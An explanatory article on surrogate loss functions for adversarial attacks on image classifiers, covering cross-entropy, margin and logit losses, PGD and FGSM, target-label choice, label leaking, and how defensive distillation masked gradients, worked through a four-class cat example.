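# Loss functions for adversarial attacks on classifiers: confidences, margins and the choice of label

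## How a classifier's output becomes an attack objective

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gives it the wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in image classifiers in 2013, and the changes are often too small for a person to see. Researchers use these attacks largely to measure how robust a classifier is, meaning how well its labels hold up when an adversary picks the worst small change. If the attack doesn't find that change, the measurement can overstate the classifier's robustness.

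Nearly all of these searches are optimisations. A program computes one number, the loss, from the classifier's output, then adjusts the image to raise or lower the loss. The loss can be defined in many ways, and a search using one definition can miss adversarial examples that a search using another finds.

### From logits to a label

A classifier with K classes ends in K raw scores, the logits z_1 to z_K, which can take any real value. The softmax function turns them into confidences:

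p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The confidences lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so people usually treat p_i as the probability that the input belongs to class i. The classifier outputs the label with the highest confidence. Since the exponential function preserves order, this is also the label with the highest logit.

Take a classifier with four classes and a photograph of a cat, so that "cat" is the correct label.

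| Label | Logit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| cat (correct) | 4 | 0.696 |
| dog | 3 | 0.256 |
| fox | 1 | 0.035 |
| truck | 0 | 0.013 |

The exponentials of the four logits are about 54.6, 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 78.4, gives the confidences. Cat has the highest score, so the classifier is right, and dog is second. The confidences depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 10 to all four would leave them unchanged. An attack on this photograph succeeds once another logit exceeds the cat logit, whatever the winning confidence is.

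### What the attacker may change

Without a limit on changes to the input, an attacker could trivially make a classifier output "dog" by swapping in a picture of a dog. The threat model specifies which changes are allowed and what the attacker knows. Most work on attack losses assumes a white-box setting, where the attacker knows the whole model and can compute gradients through it.

The limit is usually a distance. The perturbation δ is the list of amounts that the attacker adds to the pixel values. Its L-infinity size is the largest absolute change to any single value, so a budget of ε lets the attacker change every value by up to ε. Its L2 size is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also used the L0 size, which counts the altered pixels, and noted that none of the three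 is a perfect measure of human perception.

Image files store each pixel value as one of 256 levels, which programs rescale to run from 0 to 1. The most common budget, 8/255 in L-infinity, therefore lets each value move by up to eight levels in either direction. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, uses this budget for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes. It also sets an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and an L-infinity budget of 4/255 for the larger images of ImageNet. Each CIFAR-10 budget permits changes that the other forbids. Moving all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 produces an L2 length of about 1.74, over three times the L2 budget, while the L2 budget would let a single value move by half its range.

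The altered image must also be valid, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner rounded pixels to whole intensity levels before counting an attack as successful, because their perturbations were small enough for rounding to affect the result.

These budgets are conventions, chosen so that the true label should stay the same. Very large budgets make no sense, because an attacker who may move every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that even at 8/255, the leaderboard's standard attack alters images so much that simple detection algorithms catch nearly all of them. This is a serious concern for the security of a deployed system, but it matters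 less for comparing losses, where the budget only has to be the same for every attack.

### Which mistake, and how small a change

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any incorrect label, such as dog, fox or truck for the cat photograph. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs a chosen label t. If t is truck, the lowest of the four logits must become the highest. Carlini and Wagner regarded the untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack on each incorrect label and keeping the result closest to the original image. They reported targeted results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target.

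Attacks also differ in whether they fix the perturbation budget ε. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of more than 100 attack implementations, distinguishes two families. Fixed-budget attacks look for the greatest error within a given ε and yield a success rate at that ε. Smallest-perturbation attacks look for the least change that produces an error and yield a distance for each image. The distances are more informative because one run gives the success rate at every ε, which is the share of images whose distance is ε or less. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) prefer smallest-perturbation attacks for this reason in *HO-FMN*.

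An attack that seeks the smallest perturbation still needs a numerical measure of misclassification. Carlini and Wagner's method minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a misclassification loss. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) reviews other methods that stay close to the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, and shrink the perturbation from there.

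### Why the attack needs a surrogate

Gradient methods cannot directly maximise the 0-1 loss, although it is the obvious objective. This loss equals 1 when the classifier is wrong and 0 when it is right, so its gradient with respect to the pixels is zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the decision boundary, where the loss jumps. Suppose one tiny change to the photograph raises the dog logit from 3 to 3.1 and another lowers it to 2.9. Only the first brings the classifier nearer to an error, but the 0-1 loss is 0 in both cases. Carlini and Wagner met the same obstacle in their formulation, where the constraint "the classifier outputs t" was too non-linear for existing algorithms to handle directly.

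Attackers therefore optimise a surrogate loss, a differentiable function of the logits or confidences that stands in for the yes-or-no question of whether the attack succeeds. Cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the confidence in a given label, is the most familiar.

Replacing the 0-1 loss with a surrogate can make an attack miss adversarial examples, and Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. Common surrogates are upper bounds on the 0-1 loss. This helps in training, because pushing down an upper bound pushes down the error beneath it. An attacker pushes the bound up, which doesn't guarantee that the error rises too. They give an example in which cross-entropy picks the wrong image. Suppose there are ten classes. At perturbed image A, the correct label has confidence 0.11, one incorrect label has 0.09 and the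 other eight have 0.10 each, so the classifier is still right. At perturbed image B, the correct label has 0.49 and one incorrect label has 0.51, so the classifier is wrong. Cross-entropy with the correct label is about 2.21 at A and 0.71 at B, so an attack that maximised it perfectly would choose A and report failure, even though B is an adversarial example within reach.

The margin loss, the highest incorrect logit minus the correct one, is positive exactly when the classifier errs, so its true maximum over the allowed images would settle whether an adversarial example exists. But even a loss with the right sign is a poor measure of robustness when averaged over a dataset. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) proves that, up to a positive scaling factor and a constant for each label, only the 0-1 loss always ranks models by worst-case average loss in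 the same order as by robust accuracy. It also shows that under either cross-entropy or the margin loss, a model with almost no robust accuracy can score better than one with perfect robust accuracy. The proof covers all possible scoring functions, including very artificial ones, but the paper also reports pairs of trained CIFAR-10 classifiers that cross-entropy and classification error rank in opposite orders.

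Careful evaluations avoid this second problem by using the two losses for different purposes. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) describes a general attack procedure that uses the surrogate loss to choose each step and the 0-1 loss to check whether the attack has succeeded.

### The PGD loop

The most popular way to climb a surrogate loss within a budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry and colleagues write one iteration for L-infinity as

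x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇L(x_old)) )

where α is the step size, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed set. Despite the name, the attack here goes uphill. In full, the loop runs as follows.

1. Start at the original image or, more often, at a random point within the budget.
2. Run the image through the classifier, compute the surrogate loss, and work backwards through the network to get the derivative of the loss for each pixel value.
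3. Keep only the sign of each derivative, and move each value by α in that direction.
4. Project. Clip any value that is now more than ε from its original, then clip everything to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Check the label. If it is wrong, stop; if not, go back to step 2 until the allotted steps run out.
6. Restart from a new random point, as often as computing time allows.

Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against this attack with ε = 8 and seven steps of size 2, on the 0 to 255 scale. Suppose a pixel value was originally 120 and the attack starts it at 123. If the derivative stays positive, the value goes to 125, 127 and then 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. It stays at 128 for the remaining steps. A value that was originally 252 can rise only to 255.

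The sign step suits the L-infinity limit because that limit applies to each pixel value separately. The steepest ascent therefore moves every value by the full step, whether its derivative is large or small. A single such step of size ε is the fast gradient sign method, an earlier and weaker attack. An L2 limit applies to all the values together, so changing one value more leaves less room to change the others. The step then follows the gradient itself, divided by its length, and the projection shrinks δ back to length ε if it is longer.

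More steps and restarts can make an attack much more effective. Mądry and colleagues tested a network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, at ε = 0.3. PGD reduced its accuracy to 93.2% with 40 steps and a single start, 91.8% with 100 steps, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Gowal and colleagues later reduced the same network's accuracy to 88.21%, about five points below the first result, by tuning the settings of ordinary PGD, which include the surrogate loss.

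Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images. The final cross-entropy values clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much better maxima. The clustering is good evidence about how high the loss goes, but the example from Robey and colleagues shows that the points with the highest loss need not be misclassified.

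### Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. One misclassified perturbation within the budget is enough to show that an input is not robust. When an attack fails, a better search might still have succeeded, so accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Certified methods, which prove for some inputs that no adversarial example exists, give a lower bound, but it is often far below the true value.

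The exact adversarial error is known for a few small networks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) expressed the search for adversarial examples as an integer program and solved it for every image in the MNIST test set. On a network trained for ε = 0.1, PGD found errors on 4.11% of images, and the true figure was 4.38%. On a network of the same design trained for ε = 0.4, PGD found errors on 39.22%, and the true figure was 48.98%. Using PGD alone would have given the second network a robust accuracy of about 61%, when it was actually 51%. PGD was most likely to miss an image when its nearest adversarial example was close to the edge of the perturbation budget.

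Exact methods do not scale to large models, so the only check on those is a stronger attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, re-tested over 50 classifiers from 35 papers with four attacks combined. In all but two cases they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They attributed failures of ordinary PGD to its fixed step size, which they replaced with an automatic one in Auto-PGD, and to the cross-entropy loss.

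A poor loss can make a model look safer than it is, but not weaker, because every success is a misclassified image that anyone can check. For the same reason, an evaluator may run as many attacks as time permits and count an input as broken if any of them succeeds.

### Two ways to move the scores

A surrogate loss reaches the pixels only through the logits, and the chain rule shows how:

∇L = w_1 ∇z_1 + … + w_K ∇z_K, where w_i = ∂L/∂z_i

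The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is a weighted sum of the logit gradients ∇z_i. The network and the current image determine each ∇z_i, the direction in pixel space that raises the logit of class i fastest, and the loss determines only the weights. When an attack increases the loss, a negative weight on the correct label's logit gradient pushes that logit down, and a positive weight on an incorrect label's pushes that logit up. Losses differ in whether they do one or both, for which labels, and how strongly.

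For the cat photograph, the closest wrong label is dog, whose score is one unit below cat's. An attack could cause this error by lowering cat from 4 to 2.9, raising dog from 3 to 4.1, or moving cat down to 3.4 and dog up to 3.6. A loss that only lowers cat's score doesn't specify which label should replace it. A loss that raises truck's score must close a four-unit gap and move truck past fox and dog as well as cat.

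In practice, no perturbation changes one logit alone, because all four depend on the same pixels. Cats and dogs share fur, ears and whiskers, so a change that raises the dog logit from 3 to 3.5 may well raise the cat logit from 4 to 4.5. A loss made only of the dog logit would rise by 0.5, even though the classifier would be no closer to an error.

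## 2013 to 2016: cross-entropy with the correct or an incorrect label

Cross-entropy depends on the gaps between logits, so it avoids the problem with using the dog logit alone. It was also convenient, because developers train most classifiers by lowering the cross-entropy with the correct label, −log p_y, and their software already computes the gradient of that loss with respect to the network's weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and extends the same calculation to get the gradient with respect to the pixels. The attack can then raise −log p_y to reduce the classifier's confidence in the correct label, or lower −log p_t to increase its confidence in a chosen incorrect label t.

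### A target label and a distance penalty

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that makes a classifier output a chosen label t while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. Because this problem is hard to solve exactly, they minimised

c · |r| + L_t(x + r)

Here x is the original image and L_t is the network's loss for label t, which for a softmax classifier is normally the cross-entropy −log p_t. The attack is named after the optimiser it uses, L-BFGS, which estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients.

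The number c sets how heavily the attack penalizes distance from the original image. If c is small, the attack easily produces an image that the network classifies as t, but changes the image more than necessary. If c is large, the image stays close to the original and may never be classified as t. The attack therefore solves the problem for a series of values of c and looks for the value that gives the closest image with label t. This would find the true minimum if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), but a neural network's loss is not, so the result is an approximation.

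The attack still succeeded on every image tested. AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, had classified the original photographs correctly but labelled them all "ostrich" after changes that are hard to see. On MNIST, an average change of 0.065 per pixel (root mean square, on the 0 to 1 scale) made a small network misclassify every training image. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the same network, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on only 4.3% of images. The direction of the change, which came from the loss, evidently mattered far more than its size.

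The paper's abstract describes these perturbations as maximising the network's prediction error, which would mean pushing the prediction away from the correct label. Szegedy and colleagues formalised only the targeted version, which pulls the prediction towards an incorrect label, but both ideas were present from the start.

### One step away from the correct label

The L-BFGS attack was too slow for adversarial training, in which developers generate new adversarial examples throughout training and teach the network to label them correctly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the whole optimisation with one step:

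x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L_y(x))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel value by ε in whichever direction increases L_y, the cross-entropy with the correct label. The method comes from treating the loss as a linear function of the pixels near x. Under that approximation, this step increases the loss the most when no pixel value may change by more than ε.

Goodfellow and colleagues also used the approximation to explain why adversarial examples exist. Many tiny effects add up when an image has thousands of pixel values. Suppose the gap between the dog and cat logits changes by 0.01, on average, for each unit of change in a pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so moving each by 8/255 in the direction that favors dog shifts the gap by about 0.96, nearly enough to make the classifier label the cat in our example a dog.

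With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the single step of FGSM gave a shallow softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A maxout network, a deeper design, misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The step is exactly optimal for logistic regression, which separates two classes with one linear score. The best direction is the same everywhere, so one step reaches the allowed image with the highest loss. On a logistic regression model that told threes from sevens, FGSM raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Deeper networks are nonlinear, so the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to the loss at distance ε.

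### What the two losses do to the logits

Both gradients follow from writing cross-entropy in terms of logits:

L_y = −z_y + log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to z_i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is the confidence p_i. The term −z_y adds −1 to the derivative for the correct label and nothing to the others. Hence

∂L_y/∂z_y = p_y − 1, and ∂L_y/∂z_i = p_i for every other label i.

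These are the weights in the chain rule of the previous section. Croce and Hein write the pixel gradient of cross-entropy in the same form. An attack that raises L_y pushes the correct logit down with weight 1 − p_y and each incorrect logit up in proportion to its confidence.

For a target label t, the same derivation gives ∂L_t/∂z_t = p_t − 1 and ∂L_t/∂z_i = p_i for i ≠ t. The attack lowers this loss, so it follows the negative gradient. It pushes the target logit up with weight 1 − p_t and every other logit down in proportion to its confidence p_i, including the logits of other incorrect labels.

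For the cat photograph, with confidences of 0.696, 0.256, 0.035 and 0.013, the attacks push on the logits as follows.

| Attack | cat | dog | fox | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise cross-entropy with cat | −0.304 | 0.256 | 0.035 | 0.013 |
| Lower cross-entropy with dog | −0.696 | 0.744 | −0.035 | −0.013 |
| Lower cross-entropy with fox | −0.696 | −0.256 | 0.965 | −0.013 |
| Lower cross-entropy with truck | −0.696 | −0.256 | −0.035 | 0.987 |

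The numbers in each row add up to zero, so a pixel change that raises all four logits equally has no effect on the loss. The earlier change, which raised the dog logit from 3 to 3.5 and the cat logit from 4 to 4.5, now counts as almost no progress. Cross-entropy with cat falls from 0.362 to 0.343, and cross-entropy with dog falls by the same 0.019, only because the fox and truck logits are now lower relative to the other two.

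An attacker who raises cross-entropy with cat doesn't have to choose a replacement label, but the confidences in effect determine one. Dog receives 0.256 of the total upward push of 0.304, or about 84%. If dog gains on the other labels, its confidence and its share of the push both rise, so the attack tends to settle on whichever incorrect label is ahead. When two incorrect labels are about equally likely, the attack pushes both up at once, even if the pixel changes that favour one hurt the other.

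A targeted attack towards truck raises only the truck logit and lowers the dog logit with weight 0.256. Lowering the dog logit is necessary if the image must be classified as a truck, but if any error will do, it suppresses the error that was closest to happening.

### When the gradients become small

The incorrect confidences add up to 1 − p_y, so every weight in the gradient of L_y shrinks toward 0 as p_y approaches 1. If the cat logit were 14 and the other three stayed the same, cat's confidence would be about 0.99998, and the push on its logit would fall from 0.304 to about 0.00002. The gradient is therefore weakest at the start of an attack on an image that the classifier labels correctly with high confidence. Once the classifier assigns an incorrect label and p_y is near 0, the push on the correct logit is close to 1.

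Cross-entropy with a target label, unlike cross-entropy with the correct label, gives the logits large weights at the start of an attack. At that point the target's probability p_t is usually close to 0, so the target logit has a weight of almost 1. If the classifier is confident in the correct label, that label's logit has a weight of almost −1. The weights vanish only as p_t approaches 1, after the attack has succeeded.

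*Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) divides targeted attacks into three stages. The first lasts until confidence in the current label falls below 0.9, and the last begins when confidence in the target reaches 0.9. In the first stage, the gradient of cross-entropy is approximately the gradient of the current label's logit minus that of the target's logit, so early progress is faster than with a loss that only raises the target logit. The weights on these logit gradients shrink in the middle stage. In the last stage, the cross-entropy gradient approaches zero as confidence in the target approaches 1, but at a confidence of 0.9 the target logit's gradient still has a weight of 0.1.

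The late fading limits an attacker who wants the classifier to be extremely confident in the wrong label, which was one of Ozbulak and colleagues' concerns. It doesn't distort measurements of robust accuracy, because the image already counts as an error. The early fading of L_y is more serious because it can keep the attack from causing an error.

The effect of a small gradient also depends on the attack. The L-BFGS attack minimizes the sum of the loss and a distance penalty, so the penalty dominates when the loss's gradient is small. A sign step uses only the sign of each derivative, so small derivatives work as well as large ones unless the computer rounds them to zero.

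### Repeating the step

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) repeats the single step in a loop. Its basic iterative method is the PGD loop of the previous section without the random start, and it raises L_y with a step size of one intensity level. The number of steps is min(ε + 4, 1.25ε), with ε in intensity levels. This gives ten steps for a budget of 8 and twenty for a budget of 16, which is two and four more than the minimum needed to reach the edge of the budget.

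ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them closely related, and Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found that raising L_y often led to uninteresting mistakes there, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. They introduced the iterative least-likely-class method to produce more interesting errors, such as classifying a dog as an aeroplane. The method finds the label with the lowest confidence on the original image, which is truck for the cat photograph, and takes steps that lower the cross-entropy with that label. The researchers did not present it as a better way to find errors.

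Even so, it found far more of them. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran both methods on 50,000 images against Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. The network was trained in the ordinary way and classified 78.3% of the clean images correctly.

| Iterated attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise cross-entropy with the correct label | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
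| Lower cross-entropy with the least likely label | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The figures are accuracies, so lower ones mean a stronger attack. Even with a budget of 16 levels, the method that accepted any error left a quarter of the images correctly classified, and the method that aimed for the least likely label was stronger. This is surprising because any image that ends up with the least likely label is also an untargeted success, so the stricter goal should not make an attack stronger.

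The early fading of L_y is a plausible cause. After the attack with the correct label at ε = 16, that label was the classifier's top choice for 25.9% of images and among its top five for only 28.8%, so an image that lost its correct label as the top choice nearly always lost it from the top five as well. Larger budgets barely helped with the remaining images. An attack that makes no progress on the most confidently labelled images, because their gradients round to zero, would produce this pattern. The accuracies alone can't confirm this explanation, but they show that an attack can fail badly on an undefended network even when there are plenty of adversarial examples within the budget.

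### Choosing an incorrect label

The result doesn't make the least likely label the best choice in general. Inception v3 had no defence, and at these budgets an attacker could make it assign nearly any label to nearly any image. On a robust classifier, many labels may be impossible to reach, and the least likely one starts furthest below the predicted label in confidence. An attack that targets only that label can then fail on an image for which another wrong label would have been easy to reach.

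The meaning of a success rate depends on how the target label is chosen. When Carlini and Wagner used a random target, it measured how easily an attacker can impose an arbitrary label. They also looked for the easiest and hardest targets by attacking every incorrect label, except on ImageNet, where they tried 100 random labels per image because trying them all would have taken too long.

The easiest target comes closest to what robust accuracy asks, which is whether any incorrect label is reachable. A cheaper substitute is to aim only at the runner-up, the incorrect label with the highest score. Raising L_y does something similar without committing to one label. The runner-up has the smallest gap to close, but some other label may be nearer in pixel space, because logits differ in how strongly they respond to the pixels. If the logits were straight-line functions of the image, the L-infinity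 budget needed to reach label t would be

(z_y − z_t) / S_t

where S_t is the sum of the absolute derivatives of z_t − z_y over all pixel values, and limits on the pixel range are left aside. Suppose S is 20 for dog and 100 for fox. Dog needs a budget of 1/20 = 0.05. Fox ranks below dog but needs only 3/100 = 0.03, which fits within 8/255 while dog does not. An attack on the runner-up alone would report that the photograph is robust. Gowal and colleagues later guarded against this by trying every incorrect label, or only the highest-ranked ones to save time.

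Aiming at the least likely label tests whether an attack can cause a severe error, in which the classifier predicts the label it originally ranked last. A classifier that resists this attack may still be vulnerable to milder errors, so the attack is not a safe measure of robustness on its own.

Single-step attacks give a less consistent ranking than the iterated ones. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, one step towards the least likely label left the ordinary Inception v3 with an accuracy of 27% to 31%, depending on ε, while one step away from the correct label left it with roughly 31% to 37%. In *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018), however, FGSM with the correct label reduced accuracy more than one step towards a random or least likely label, both on an ordinary network and on adversarially trained ones. A single gradient only roughly approximates the best direction for either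 goal, and the quality of the approximation probably varies between networks.

The least-likely-class attack was the strongest on the original network, but its images were the most likely to stop working when photographed or transferred to another network. Kurakin and colleagues printed their adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone, and classified the photographs. At ε = 16, accuracy on the least-likely-class images rose from 1.0% for the digital files to 60.0% for the photographs, while accuracy on the FGSM images stayed at about 36%. They used only 102 images per condition, but the gap is large. They also transferred successful adversarial images to a second Inception v3 with different random starting weights, which misclassified 56% of the FGSM images and 13% of the least-likely-class ones. They suggested that iterated attacks overfit to the particular network. Overfitting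 would be a disadvantage when the attacker lacks access to the model, but it is irrelevant to a white-box measurement.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues found a further problem with attacks that use the correct label when they applied adversarial training to ImageNet. They trained Inception v3 on batches of 32 images and replaced half of each batch with adversarial versions, drawing ε at random for each image. In one experiment they made the adversarial images for both training and testing with FGSM, and in another they used one step towards the least likely label for both.

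| Training and test attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with the correct label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step to the least likely label | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The network was more accurate on images attacked with FGSM than on clean ones. At ε = 8, it must have misclassified at least 12% of the images when they were clean and classified them correctly after the attack. An attack is always allowed to leave an image unchanged, so if accuracy under attack exceeds clean accuracy, the test is defective.

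Kurakin and colleagues called the effect label leaking. They count a label as leaked when the network correctly classifies an adversarial image made with the correct label but misclassifies the corresponding adversarial image made without it. They attribute the effect to FGSM's single sign step, a simple, predictable transformation that depends on the image, the network and the correct label. A network that sees many such images in training can learn to recognise the pattern that accompanies each label. The attacker then unintentionally reveals the correct label through the perturbation, even for images that the network would otherwise have misclassified.

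Label leaking disappeared when they used one-step attacks that did not need the correct label. It also disappeared with iterated attacks, presumably because several steps give more varied and less predictable perturbations. They also found leaking in Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, where 79 labels out of 10,000 leaked at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed this before because ordinary adversarial errors outnumbered the leaked labels.

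They recommended that robustness evaluations stop using FGSM with the correct label. Evaluations could instead use FGSM with the label the classifier predicts, or a one-step attack that doesn't depend on the correct label, such as a step towards the least likely one. Using the predicted label changes the attack only on images that the classifier already gets wrong, because on the others the predicted label is the correct one. This prevents a leaked label from correcting the classifier's errors and inflating its measured accuracy, but the network may still resist the attack on the other images for reasons other than robustness.

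The two substitutes gave very different results in adversarial training. Kurakin and colleagues trained networks for 90,000 steps and then tested them with FGSM at ε = 8. Training with the predicted label gave an accuracy of 40.9%, hardly better than the 37.9% of a network without adversarial training. Training with one step towards the least likely label gave 76.2%, and one step towards a random label gave 76.5%.

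Later work cast doubt on whether the leaked label is the whole explanation. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack did not use correct labels, and treats it as a natural result of one-step adversarial training. It finds a slightly negative correlation between the gradients before and after the perturbation at some small values of ε, so a step that should raise the loss could lower it.

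In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and Papernot found that one-step adversarial training creates small, sharp curves in the loss around each data point. The gradient at the original image then points in an unhelpful direction, although adversarial examples still exist nearby. This is a form of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attack but the model doesn't become robust. Adding a small random step before the gradient step escaped the curved region and produced a powerful one-step attack.

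Masking and leaked labels could both contribute, but masking would persist after the attacker stopped using the correct label. The results for iterated attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* support this. A network trained on one-step adversarial images made with the least likely label was about 74% accurate against the same one-step attack at ε = 16, and it showed no label leaking. The iterated version of that attack, with the same target label, reduced such a network's accuracy to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for a network without adversarial training.

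## 2016 to 2017: from confidences to logits

Gradient masking also explains the apparent success of defensive distillation, then a popular defence. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reported that distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on an MNIST network and from 87.89% to 5.11% on a CIFAR-10 network. Carlini and Wagner then attacked distilled networks with a loss built from logits instead of confidences, and succeeded every time.

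### Training at a high temperature

Ordinary distillation trains a small network to copy the confidences of a larger one. Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same design, and trains both with a modified softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

T is the temperature. T = 1 gives the usual softmax, and a higher T brings the confidences closer together. At T = 100, the cat photograph's logits of 4, 3, 1 and 0 would give confidences between 0.245 and 0.255. The procedure has four steps.

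1. Train a network on the correct labels at a high temperature.
2. Run it on the training images and record its confidences at the same temperature.
3. Train a second network at that temperature, using the recorded confidences as its labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

Papernot and colleagues expected the recorded confidences to teach the second network how classes resemble each other, for example that a handwritten 7 looks a little like a 1. They hoped that this would make it less overconfident and less sensitive to small changes. They also derived how a confidence responds to a pixel value x_j:

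∂p_i/∂x_j = (p_i / T) · Σ_l p_l (∂z_i/∂x_j − ∂z_l/∂x_j)

With the logits fixed, raising T shrinks this derivative. In their experiments, distillation reduced the gradients that attacks rely on by a factor of up to 10^30. They took this as evidence of a smoother and more robust classifier.

### Why the attacks found no gradient

Training adapts the logits to the temperature. To give the cat photograph confidences of 0.696, 0.256, 0.035 and 0.013 at T = 100, a network needs logits of 400, 300, 100 and 0. Carlini and Wagner measured this effect by adding up the absolute values of each image's logits. The sum averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at T = 100.

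Resetting the temperature to 1 leaves these large logits in place. The confidence in dog is then about exp(−100), or 4 × 10^−44, and the confidences in fox and truck are far smaller. In 32-bit arithmetic, cat's confidence rounds to exactly 1, so cross-entropy with the correct label gives the cat logit a weight of exactly 0, and even the sign step fails. However, the temperature at test time does not change which logit is highest, so resetting it cannot remove any adversarial examples.

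In exact arithmetic, cross-entropy with a target label should avoid this problem, because its weights are close to 1 at the start of an attack. But a program that computes the target's confidence before taking its logarithm rounds that confidence to zero. Carlini and Wagner found that the L-BFGS attack failed for this reason, and that it worked again if they divided the logits by T before the softmax or replaced cross-entropy with a loss on the logits. Dividing by T did not fix the fast gradient sign method, and they could not explain why.

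Papernot and colleagues measured the drop from 95% to 0.5% with a different attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). It changes a few pixels at a time, choosing those that raise the output for the target label and lower the sum of the other outputs. When they tested distillation, they computed JSMA from confidences, so its derivatives vanished too.

A version of JSMA that uses logits also failed on distilled networks, even though its gradients did not vanish. This version weights the logits of all incorrect labels equally, even those of labels far behind. If a pixel change raised the dog logit by 10 and the truck logit by 15, the attack would reject the change when aiming for dog, even if truck had no chance of becoming the top label. Distillation enlarges all differences between logits, including irrelevant ones like this. An attack therefore needs to compare the right logits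 as well as avoid the softmax.

Carlini and Wagner also tested whether temperature gave protection. In the original work on MNIST, the saliency-map attack succeeded 91% of the time at T = 1, 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. With Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, the average distance to an adversarial example had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) therefore notes that defensive distillation can be considered gradient masking.

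Distilled networks were still slightly harder to attack. For the easiest target label, the average L2 distance rose from 1.36 to 1.7 on MNIST and from 0.17 to 0.36 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 distance remained below the L2 budget of 0.5 that RobustBench later adopted.

### Seven candidate objectives

Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives for the attacker to minimise. Each was intended to be zero or negative when the classifier outputs the target label t and positive otherwise. In the table, P is the highest confidence among the other labels minus p_t, and M is the highest logit among the other labels minus z_t. The softplus function, log(1 + exp(a)), is a smooth version of max(a, 0).

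| Objective | Formula as printed | Built from |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | 1 − L_t, where L_t is cross-entropy with t | logarithm of a confidence |
| f2 | max(P, 0) | confidences |
| f3 | softplus(P) − log 2 | confidences |
| f4 | max(0.5 − p_t, 0) | one confidence |
| f5 | −log(2p_t − 2) | logarithm of a confidence |
| f6 | max(M, 0) | logits |
| f7 | softplus(M) − log 2 | logits |

Two of the printed formulas cannot be right. Minimising f1 would raise the cross-entropy with the target, driving the classifier away from that label. f5 takes the logarithm of 2p_t − 2, which is never positive because p_t is at most 1, so f5 is undefined.

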